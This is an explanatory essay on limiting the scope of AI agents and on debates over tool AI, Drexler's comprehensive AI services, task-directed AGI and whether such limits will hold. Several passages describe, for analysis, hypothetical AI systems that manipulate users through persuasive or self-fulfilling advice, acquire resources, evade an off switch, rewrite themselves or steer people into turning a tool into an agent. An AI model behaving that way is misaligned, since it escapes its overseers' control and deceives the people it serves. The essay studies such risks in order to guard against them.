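# Limiting the Scope of Autonomous AI Agents as a Route to Advanced AI

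## What it means to limit an agent's scope

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with some independence. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent booking a trip searches for fares, compares them, fills in the airline's form and pays. These products are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that 24 of them had come out, or gained major new abilities to act, in 2024 or 2025.

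Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build a single system that is both general and autonomous. OpenAI, for example, defines its target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). Supporters of limiting agents' scope propose instead to reach advanced AI, meaning AI that does expert-level work across many fields, through agents that each have a narrow task, limited permissions and limited freedom to act.

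Suppose an online clothes shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's returns policy, and then either issues a refund or explains the refusal. The agent's scope is the set of tasks the shop means it to do, together with the data, tools and actions the shop authorises for them. In this case, the scope includes refund requests, the relevant order records, a tool that issues refunds and a way to reply to customers. Setting prices and reading staff email are outside the scope, even if the agent could do them well.

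Limiting an agent's scope is different from containing it, which means keeping its effects inside a chosen boundary, whatever it tries to do. An agent can leave its scope without breaking containment, for instance by paying a small refund to a customer whose return period ran out months ago. It can also break containment while doing its assigned task, for instance by getting into an accounting system it has no permission to use in order to issue a legitimate refund.

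### Four places to set a limit

A scope restriction is any deliberate limit on an agent's task, knowledge, permissions or independence, and the shop could set a limit on each.

The task is the easiest part of an agent's scope to limit. A shop, for example, can instruct its agent to handle refund requests for orders from the past 30 days and pass everything else to staff. It can also make the job a bounded task, with a defined result, a limited budget of resources and an end, so that the agent closes a request and stops. Or it can fix the order of the steps in ordinary software and leave the agent to carry out each one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed agent of this last kind, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in that order,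 and it works independently only within each step.

Another way to limit an agent is to limit its model, the trained neural network at its core. The shop could commission a small model trained on little besides refund correspondence, or a developer could try to suppress particular knowledge in a larger model after training (machine unlearning). A model that never learned to write software will not write any, whatever instructions a customer puts in a message.

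Permissions and environment are the limits security engineers know best. The rule of least privilege gives a program only the permissions its task needs, and a sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The refund agent might get read access to orders, no internet access, and a refund tool that rejects any sum above a cap. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) distinguish two types of agent partly on these grounds. General-purpose agents have broadly useful tools, such as control of a keyboard and mouse. Domain-specific agents have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools relevant to them. For example, an airline's support agent can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the web or run arbitrary code.

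Finally, the shop decides when a person must approve the agent's actions. It could require approval for every refund, only for refunds above $50 (a sample rule from Hong and colleagues), or for none, with a manager reading the log on Fridays. An agent's autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving its steps.

Under Singapore's guidance, organisations that deploy agents should settle much of this in advance. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry, MDDI, lists choosing suitable uses, limiting autonomy and access to tools and data, and setting checkpoints where a person must give approval. IMDA, which developed the framework, counts reversibility among the factors that determine how risky an agent's actions are. Reversibility can help an organisation decide which actions a person should check. The shop can correct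 a wrongly refused refund the next morning, but it usually can't recover money sent to a fraudster, so if its staff have time to approve only a few actions, they should check large outgoing payments.

These limits fail in different ways. Instructions change how likely a model is to take an action, but they don't make any action impossible. A cap in the payment software holds however the model behaves, unless the software has a flaw or someone changes the setting. Approval depends on the reviewer staying attentive, even after hundreds of requests. Strict containment therefore has to come mainly from permissions and environment. But a cap checks only the size of a refund, not its purpose, so it still allows small improper refunds.

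### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A widely used scheme describes AI systems by three properties. Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He considers systems that are high in all three the most dangerous and wants governments to prohibit them.

The standard examples each lack at least one of the three properties. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does nothing else and does not act on its own. A robotic lawn mower works without supervision but is neither intelligent nor versatile. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but it would still pose little risk of escaping human control because it could only drive. The refund agent has a narrow task and is autonomous to the extent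 that the shop lets it act without approval. Its intelligence is that of the model inside it, which may be very high.

The boundaries are less clear than the examples suggest. Aguirre's table classifies AlphaFold as narrow AI, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, as a predictor of diverse classes of biological molecules. The properties are also not independent. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing capability very hard in any one of them tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He also points out that driving, nominally a narrow task, requires extensive knowledge of the world to do safely.

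The three properties also don't measure what a system can reach, which matters especially for scope. Two refund agents with the same model, the same task and the same freedom to act without approval score alike even if one works through a capped refund tool and the other has full access to the shop's bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four properties: autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy, which is roughly a system's power to change its surroundings. They use these to profile systems as different as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, and a Claude model with tools. Of the four, permissions control efficacy, which is often the easiest for an operator to reduce.

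### Five levels of user involvement

Autonomy needs a finer scale because a person can be involved in an agent's work in very different ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to the shop, with an employee as the user.

| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee works through the requests and calls on the agent to find an order or draft a reply. |
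| 2 | Collaborator | Employee and agent divide the requests between them. The employee can edit the agent's work or take over a case at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the employee's judgement on, say, whether a stain counts as a fault. The employee can send comments but cannot take over directly. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the employee only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, or for a sign-off on a consequential action. |
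| 5 | Observer | The employee can read the log and switch the agent off, and nothing else. |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on the tools available. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency.

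Their test for the level is less clear-cut than the definition. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent reaches a chosen success threshold. The amount of involvement it needed determines the level. An agent that stops to ask because its developer designed it that way can therefore get the same level as one that fails when left alone, even though only the first was deliberately limited.

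It also matters who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. If the refund agent answers customers directly, the customer fits that definition, but letting customers approve their own refunds would not check the agent. To limit the agent's scope, the approval has to come from someone responsible for the shop.

An agent with a narrow task can still have a high level of autonomy. Among the products that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, the chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3 and the browser agents at 4 to 5. People configure agents for business processes at level 1 or 2, but once in service these agents often run at levels 3 to 5, starting work when an email arrives or a database record changes, with nobody involved in the individual case. HubSpot's business agents, for example, require approval by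 default but can run without it when an automatic trigger starts them.

Pan and colleagues found more cautious use in their survey of practitioners with agents in production or pilot use. 68% reported that the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. The two findings are compatible because Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version that a customer could readily configure, while Pan and colleagues asked teams what they actually run. One reason to keep runs short is that errors accumulate. If each step goes right 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). This reason weakens as models make fewer errors per step, so the step counts from 2025 may not last.

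### Narrow products, general models

AlphaFold is itself a narrow model, and new instructions can't make it do an unrelated task such as processing refunds. Most of today's narrow agents instead use a general-purpose model, which is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, and give it narrow instructions and a short list of tools.

The most direct evidence comes from Pan and colleagues' interviews with 20 deployment teams. Seventeen used closed-source frontier models, and ten of those named a Claude or GPT model. Fourteen used their models as supplied, with no further training. Five fine-tuned a model on their own examples, but four of these combined it with off-the-shelf models. The agents' narrowness came instead from how the teams set them up. Sixteen of the 20 ran the agent through a predefined workflow, and the teams described bounding its behaviour through prompts and limited tools.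 The sample is small and leans towards the Americas and the researchers' own professional contacts. The researchers offer it as qualitative evidence, not as a measure of prevalence.

Staufer and colleagues' index of agents suggests the same from the supply side. Nearly all the agents in it run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The index excludes domain-specific agents such as the refund agent, but 13 of its 30 entries are platforms on which businesses build such agents.

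Of the four places to set a limit, most operators use the task, the permissions and the approvals, and leave the model unchanged. This makes narrow agents cheap to build and just as cheap to widen. A shop that wants its refund agent to negotiate with suppliers as well needs a new paragraph of instructions and another tool, but no retraining. The agent that answers its customers also keeps the general-purpose model's abilities that the shop has no use for, such as writing software.

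### Four premises

The claim that bounded agents are a route to advanced AI combines four premises, and it is possible to accept some and reject others:

1. Developers and operators can hold agents to a scope.
2. Agents that stay within a scope are useful enough to be worth building.
3. Such agents suffice for what people want from advanced AI, or at least help in reaching more capable systems safely.
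4. The limits last as models become more capable and developers compete.

A shop with a well-behaved refund agent has some evidence for the first two premises. It has almost none for the third, because a method that works for refunds may be useless for research. The fourth premise is about time, and a year of good behavior by an agent running on one model is weak evidence of how it will behave on the next.

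How strong the third and fourth premises must be depends on the version of the claim. If bounded agents are meant as a permanent substitute for general autonomous systems, they must suffice, and their limits must hold indefinitely. If they are meant as an intermediate stage, they need only help, and the limits need only hold until something better can replace them, but proponents of this version must explain what that replacement would be.

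## Arguments that bounded agents can lead to advanced AI

Researchers have proposed ways to reach advanced AI under deliberate limits since at least 2012, but they restrict different things. Some want a system that knows as much as possible and never acts. Others want many systems that do act, each on a small task. They also mean different things by a route to advanced AI:

1. Developers stay with limited systems for good and get the benefits of advanced AI from those.
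2. People use limited systems to gain time or do safety research, and build something more capable once they know how to control it.
3. Developers assemble many bounded systems into a collection that can do whatever a general system could.

Relying on limited systems permanently is the most demanding approach, while using them to gain time may require them to do only a few tasks. Combining limited systems into a larger one works only if the limits on each part still have some effect when the parts work together.

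### Advice without action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that expected advanced AI to be an agent pursuing a goal and wanted to make that goal safe. He objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, and gave Google Maps as an example. Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, but it only displays them. The user can change the settings, choose another route or ignore the advice.

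Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one step of a program. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software allowed this separation.

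Karnofsky's tool AI is therefore restricted only in its autonomy. Unlike a refund agent, it can be as general and intelligent as its developers can make it. He expected it to be controllable because a person sees each plan before anything happens, and because the program has no aim that deceiving the user would serve. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deception. He also thought a general tool would help so much in working out how to build a safe agent that it could make earlier theory on the subject obsolete. His proposal is therefore also a way to gain time and do safety research.

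Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. One was that advanced AI will have to improve itself and so become an agent. He replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. If a tool needs more data, it can report what it would collect and why, and people can stop reviewing such requests as they gain experience with them. Developers might also build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, and he thought the remedy was security measures against reckless developers. This last answer is a significant concession, because it is easy to add the step that turns a tool into an agent, and a tool's safety then depends on people who may not want to keep it a tool.

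Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, criticised the reporting step in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that no program can check every possible action, so the plan it finds depends on the shortcuts in its search as well as on the quantity it maximises. Users often cannot check the plan themselves, because the full reasoning can be too large. A chess program's full reason for moving a pawn, for example, is a tree of billions of positions. If developers respond by rewarding explanations that users understand, the system acquires a goal that involves the user's mind, and such goals go wrong in unexpected ways. For instance, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could score well by making a gloomy forecast that comes true because the user believes it.

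In the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Karnofsky proposed an experiment rather than a theory. He supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Developers would have the program compute a plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. The routines for printing and answering would be fixed and not maximise anything. Developers would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many rounds had gone well.

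Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its sensory input using programs whose internal representations nobody can interpret, so developers could give it a goal about that input but not about the outside world. This objection is strong against AIXI but weaker against language models, because users can ask them about the world in ordinary words. It is still hard to tell whether a language model's answers reflect the computation that produced them.

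The worry about manipulation has a partial solution, which K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, compared two ways to train an adviser. Let V(a) be the expected value of the outcome if the client follows advice a, V₀ the value if the client ignores it, and p(a) the probability that the client follows it. An adviser trained to bring about good outcomes maximises

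p(a)·V(a) + (1 − p(a))·V₀.

Whenever V(a) is greater than V₀, raising p(a) improves the score, so the training rewards pressure and distortion. Developers can instead train the adviser to maximise V(a) alone, the value of the outcome if the client accepts the advice. The score then no longer includes p(a), so training doesn't reward persuasion. But the client still has to trust the adviser's estimate of V(a), and Drexler concedes that companies competing for customers may favour appealing advice over good advice.

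Karnofsky himself partly retreated from his support for tools. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also makes a system's reasoning very hard to inspect, and he had counted on being able to inspect it. He still saw potential in tools, but also a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls once suspecting that the distinction between tools and agents explained why AI experts seemed unworried. He later concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. The writer Gwern Branwen has also argued on economic grounds that agents will outcompete tools.

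Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, revived the separation of advice from action in 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which goes further than Karnofsky's tool because it does not look for a best action at all. It explains observations and estimates probabilities. One component, the world model, generates theories that could account for the data. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

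P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over the theories.

Averaging the predictions of different theories is a safety measure. Suppose two theories explain a drug's trial results equally well, but one predicts liver failure and the other rules it out. A system that picks one theory may report no danger, while a system that averages them reports a 50% chance of liver failure.

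Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system to speed up science, including safety research, and to help work out whether and how people could build safe superintelligent agents. They also propose it as a guardrail for existing agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

Non-agentic design does not prevent people from turning a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio and colleagues appeal to developers and policymakers to choose the safer path. The design also faces a technical difficulty, because no computer can average over every relevant theory and a neural network has to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power,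 but their paper sets out a research plan and does not demonstrate such a system at scale.

### General capability from bounded services

The most detailed case for assembling advanced AI from bounded agents is Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Drexler wrote it in response to a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself, becomes superintelligent and pursues a goal in the world. He meant CAIS partly as a description of how people already develop AI and partly as advice to continue that way.

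Drexler starts from the premise that people want services from AI, meaning tasks done for a client, such as translating a contract or designing a spacecraft. Many services are bounded. A translation system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It might use superhuman knowledge of chemistry or psychology to get the wording right, but it doesn't need to plan for the future of the world. Theorists of AI risk expect an agent with almost any open-ended goal to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with most goals. Drexler thinks this applies to goals of indefinite scope, but he argues that self-protection and acquiring resources only get in the way of a service that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time.

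Drexler argues that optimising a system harder for a bounded task makes it less dangerous, provided that developers penalise computing and unintended effects. An ability that the task does not need then lowers the system's score, so stronger optimisation tends to remove it. Drexler expects this to leave the system's components no spare computing for unrelated goals such as world domination. To keep the system narrow, developers can even set the penalty for computing above its real cost.

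Next he applies the same reasoning to AI research. If advances in AI will let people gradually automate every human task, then people can also automate all the human tasks that remain in AI research. These include improving training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, none of which requires universal competence. Optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, with a given amount of computing and a deadline. AI tools can therefore produce better ones, at increasing speed, without any single system rewriting itself.

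Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services therefore has general intelligence if one of the services is to develop new services. Drexler intends the "comprehensive" in the name to cover everything that "general" covers in AGI. Suppose the online clothes shop wants to forecast demand for winter coats and no suitable system exists. Development services would discuss the request with the owner, suggest designs, train and test a forecasting system, and install a fixed version that only forecasts demand.

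From this he concludes that a general agent would offer no compelling extra value. It could do only what the services could do, and it would be harder to develop because all the same functions would have to be built into one system. It would also come later, because an AI capable of improving itself would be an excellent tool for ordinary AI development, and its developers could use it for that before it acquired the wider skills needed to seize control.

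CAIS gives people several ways to keep control. Developers can withhold information from a component, restrict the size of its model, clear its memory between tasks and have independent systems criticise each other's proposals. They can also separate learning from acting. In Drexler's example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars pools the experience of N vehicles, gathering it N times as fast as a single car could, then trains a new version centrally and tests it before sending it to the cars. He argues that people can set the aims of basic AI research and monitor it without approving each step, so oversight need not slow it down. Applications need more human involvement, but finding out what users want is part of developing them anyway.

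The argument about training has held up poorly. Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single large language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. A shop pays very little extra for a refund agent that can also write software, so cost does not lead it to choose an agent without that ability. Four years after the book, Drexler conceded that language models show how one system can have broad abilities, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. He also noted that a general model is easy to adapt to a focused role, but an operator can widen that role just as easily.

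Drexler himself raises the most serious objection to CAIS, which is that services that can build any AI system can also build a dangerous general agent. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, accepts that CAIS would lower the barriers to building such agents, and expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it. He answers that if superintelligent services come first, people can use them for security and for research on controlling agents, so the world would be ready when a dangerous agent appears. This requires defenders to put those services to use in time. Drexler also leaves open whether services that work together could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

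A collection of services could also do harm even if each one works as intended. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worried that services will be better at objective goals, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a site's users real value. They could therefore strengthen some of society's worst tendencies. Drexler lists similar risks, including addictive products and help for malicious users, but the only solutions he offers are better policy and defensive uses of AI.

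### A few bounded tasks

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that tool AI was an obvious solution, but he proposed limits of his own. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The alternative is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. A task-directed AGI differs from Karnofsky's tool because it acts, and from Drexler's services because it is a single general system. The proposal limits the size of each task and the power the system uses to complete it.

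A task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe because it can ask its users questions before and during a task, and because people have less to specify. Describing "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than describing everything that humans value. Even so, Arbital says that choosing a task-directed AGI over a Sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

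A system with limited tasks may also need only limited powers. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky sums up the approach as "don't run the search". It is safer for developers to keep a system from searching through dangerous plans at all than to let it search and try to ensure that it returns a harmless one. For example, a system could understand materials and machines deeply but not model human minds in any detail, which should leave it poorly equipped to manipulate its operators.

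He sees two obstacles. More power and intelligence help with almost any task, so developers would have to block the system's reasons for acquiring them wherever those reasons arise. And a general system does not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so developers cannot simply make it good at one and bad at the other.

Even a task that sounds bounded may not produce bounded behaviour. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The system must not paint everything else too, just to make sure it covers anything that might count as a car. It must not run people over on the way or choose a poisonous paint because it is cheap. If it builds tiny machines to do the painting, its off switch must stop those machines too. It should also ask before developing new technology or taking more resources.

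A system told to accept any result that is good enough might still rewrite itself to pursue the goal without limit, because that would also give a good enough result. Yudkowsky therefore lists "mild optimization" as an open problem. The aim is to build a system that does a job well, stops, and does not create another system that tries harder.

Limiting an AGI to these tasks was meant to gain time, not to run an economy. Yudkowsky expects that once one group can build AGI, others will be able to within months or a few years, and that one of those groups will then destroy the world. The first group would therefore have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", a single feat large enough to prevent this. His usual example is to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He offered it in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which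 the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed, to show how much power such an act needs, and did not consider it the easiest one to carry out safely.

The system therefore has to be weak enough to control but strong enough to change the course of history. Ngo hoped that the first AI systems capable of groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world than at science, even if they were not narrow. Yudkowsky doubted this because he thinks intelligence and agency are very strongly linked. If he is right, limiting the task does little to limit the danger from the system that performs it.

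In the comments on Arbital's page, Christiano objected that a system that needs people for every medium-term or long-term decision will soon become impractical. People would need AI help to make those decisions, and the AI systems helping them would need human decisions too, so the effort could grow exponentially. He preferred a system that predicts what its user would say and consults the user only occasionally. Yudkowsky answered that predicting human judgement well enough to rely on it is probably much harder than building a cautious system that avoids large side effects and asks about the ones it expects. If the cautious system makes a mistake about human values, the only result may be an unnecessary question.

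The page also says that a task-directed AGI has a drawback that better engineering would not remove. Because it obeys whoever gives it orders, it tempts its users to misuse it for as long as they have it, whereas a Sovereign would pose that temptation mainly to its makers during development.

### Limited systems for good

Aguirre, by contrast, wants people to stay with limited systems, at least until they know how to control stronger ones. His proposed ban on systems that are high in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once would allow systems that are very strong in one or two of these. He calls such systems tool AI, a wider use of the term than Karnofsky's, and argues that they can provide most of what people hope to get from AGI, including faster progress in science and medicine. They should be easier to control because each lacks something it would need to escape human control or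 to replace people broadly.

Aguirre's rules become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. For the riskiest systems he asks for quantified guarantees, which means the developer has to show in advance that the probability of major harm is below a set level. Nobody yet knows how to calculate a credible figure for a large neural network, so in practice the requirement would be a ban for now, which fits his aim.

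The main difficulty is that the three properties tend to rise together, so a regulator may not notice when a permitted system has become a prohibited one. Aguirre therefore proposes additional measures that do not depend on judging generality or autonomy. He would cap the computing that goes into a model at 10²⁷ operations and the rate at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. Operations are much easier to count than generality is to measure, but better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so governments would have to keep lowering the caps to hold capability at the same level. Strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties would also give companies a financial reason to avoid coming close to that combination.

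Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, used similar language in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He rejected the goal of an unbounded, highly autonomous system and proposed AI that exceeds human ability on particular problems, mostly within one domain, and remains under human control. His main examples included medicine and clean energy. This approach would reach advanced AI one field at a time. Microsoft later drafted a code of conduct for its models that also puts human control first.

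Medicine shows both the appeal of the idea and its weak point. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while physicians working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20%. But MAI-DxO got that result by organising a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, into a panel of simulated doctors, so only the product was confined to medicine. Another of Suleyman's examples, a personal AI companion for everyone, is hardly domain-specific.

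Suleyman admits that nobody has a reassuring answer for how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He says developers will have to keep working on containment and alignment for as long as such systems exist. Restricting the domain may make that work easier, but he does not explain how Microsoft would keep a general-purpose model within a restricted domain.

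## Arguments that the limits will not hold

Critics of limited AI raise two kinds of objection. Some expect people to remove the limits, because a limited system is slower or less capable than an unlimited one. Others expect the limits to fail even if everyone wants to keep them, because a very capable system will have the means and a reason to get past them.

### Human review as a bottleneck

The fullest case that people will remove the limits is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. By an agent, Gwern means a system that both acts and learns from the results. He has an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic one goes as follows:

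1. When a person must approve or carry out what an AI system proposes, the person takes up a growing share of the total time as the system gets faster.
2. Removing the person therefore brings a growing gain.
3. In markets and in war, users who take that gain beat users who don't.
4. Users will therefore replace tools with agents, unless the agents are considerably worse.

The first premise applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. Suppose a job needs 30 minutes of work by an agent and 30 minutes of review by a person. An agent ten times faster finishes its part in 3 minutes, which cuts the total from 60 minutes to 33. Even an infinitely fast agent would only cut it to 30. Dropping the review would halve the total with the original agent, but would cut it from 33 minutes to 3 with the faster one, so removing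 the reviewer saves a larger share of the time as the agent improves.

Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm would be at a crippling disadvantage if a person caused half the delay in each decision. He also cites the US drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones. The Pentagon had insisted that it would always involve a person in the decision, but by 2019 its papers discussed autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

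Human reviewers may also stop making agents' work more accurate. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, decided more and more games. If the same happens to people who review agents' work, their reviews will take time and introduce errors.

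The calculation assumes that a person reviews every job in full, but an operator could instead review one job in ten at random, which would cut the average review time to 6 minutes per job. Nine out of ten isolated errors would then get through, but an error that keeps recurring would have a 90% chance of appearing in the sample within 22 occurrences.

Dropping review also makes sense only if the time saved is worth more than the errors that review would prevent. If half an hour of review costs $30 and 2% of jobs contain an error that the reviewer would catch, review pays for itself when the average error costs more than $1,500. A bank may have good reason to spend $30 reviewing a large transfer, but a shop has no reason to spend that much on a $50 refund. The pressure to drop review is therefore strongest where errors cost the operator little, either because the errors are minor or because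 someone else bears the cost and the law doesn't make the operator pay.

The economic argument also counts mainly against approval, which is only one of the four places to set a limit. A cap on refunds takes no one's time, so it doesn't become a bottleneck as the agent speeds up, and a shop that stops reviewing refunds can keep the cap. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, or even stop it in places, but he thinks the pressure to make that move will always exist.

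### Agency as a source of intelligence

Gwern's second argument applies even to people who only want advice. Learning involves many choices, such as which examples to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. A system that learns from results how to make these choices does better than one whose designers fixed them in advance. Gwern calls this kind of learning agency, so he concludes that the best agents will also be more intelligent than the best tools.

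A system that chooses its trials can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find, to within a dollar, the highest price between $0 and $100 that customers will pay for a coat. Trying prices at random takes on the order of 100 trials, but always trying the middle of the remaining range takes 7. In simple problems like this, choosing the trials reduces the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed.

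Gwern also gives examples from real systems. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead developer called this the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

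However, Gwern counts very different things as actions. A neural network that gives some words in a document more attention than others is making a choice in his sense, but this affects nothing outside the computer. The same is true of most of his other examples, such as choosing the amount of computation, the order of the training examples or the design of the network. A refund agent can benefit from all of these without any new permissions. Only experiments and other actions in the outside world conflict with limits on scope, and developers can often gather experience from such actions separately from the system's ordinary work, as in Drexler's example of the self-driving cars. The argument is therefore stronger against systems that never act, such as Karnofsky's tool, than against bounded agents.

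Gwern also doubts that restricting a system to giving advice confines it. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic. Google presumably also tests variations of the app on users and keeps the ones that increase use. The program and its users together then behave like an agent whose goal nobody has stated.

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared large language models to forklifts. A person driving a forklift can move more than a champion weightlifter, but the driver still decides where the load goes. Barak thinks a large language model can add intelligence to a person or an agent in the same way. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing used to build a model like GPT-3.5 went into predicting the next piece of text, and that only a small amount of further training turned it into a chatbot.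 A system can take trillions of learning steps on existing text, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

Barak claims that a large predictor supplies most of the intelligence and a small adaptation turns it into a particular agent. He does not deny that people will build useful agents. Because many agents can share one predictor, he expects many competing agents rather than a single dominant one, though he says this might not be safer. A commenter agreed that predictors supply much of the intelligence, but replied that people can very easily turn a predictor into an agent and that competition encourages them to.

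Barak has a good answer to Gwern's claim that high intelligence requires agency. He gives less reason to expect limits to last, because the layer that determines an agent's role is easy to change. His 99.9% figure is an estimate from 2023, and developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. The share of computing spent on a stage of training is also a poor measure of how much that stage changes a model's behaviour. Looking back in 2023, Drexler noted that language models had learned a great deal without acting, but that they could readily play the part of an agent with goals when prompted.

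### Advice that turns a tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice could lead people to turn it into an agent. Suppose people ask a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent and could work on the goal directly. The best plans make the most of the available resources, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to make the tool into an agent with that goal. This plan gets better as the tool becomes more capable.

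The plan need not say this openly. It could be complicated and copy the tool's software into an agent as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

Despite its title, Armstrong's argument doesn't require a tool to want anything. If the owner of the clothes shop asks an advisory system how to clear a backlog of refunds, the most effective answer may be to let the system issue them. Karnofsky relied on a person seeing each plan before anything happens, but in this case the owner could see the plan, understand it and agree to it.

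One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that keeps acting. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to create an agent. Another commenter expected advanced tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents, and so saw little sense in speculating about a sudden change. Armstrong conceded that his argument was certain only in a toy setup, and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer.

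Developers could tell a tool to leave itself out of its plans. That would rule out the shop's plan, but not a plan whose effect on the tool is hard to see. A third commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. In practice, the limits seem more likely to fail this way, since gradual change doesn't require a brilliant or hidden plan.

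### Narrow abilities from general machinery

Yudkowsky's two obstacles to limited AGI would apply even if no one chose to widen a system's role. The first is that a general system has no separate modules for developers to weaken, and this applies to motives as well as skills. A system that picks whichever action has the best expected result may have no separate "drive" or "emotion" to remove, though Yudkowsky mentions people who hope to limit an AGI's ambitions that way. Such a system can get around a missing permission with the same search it uses to get around a missing file.

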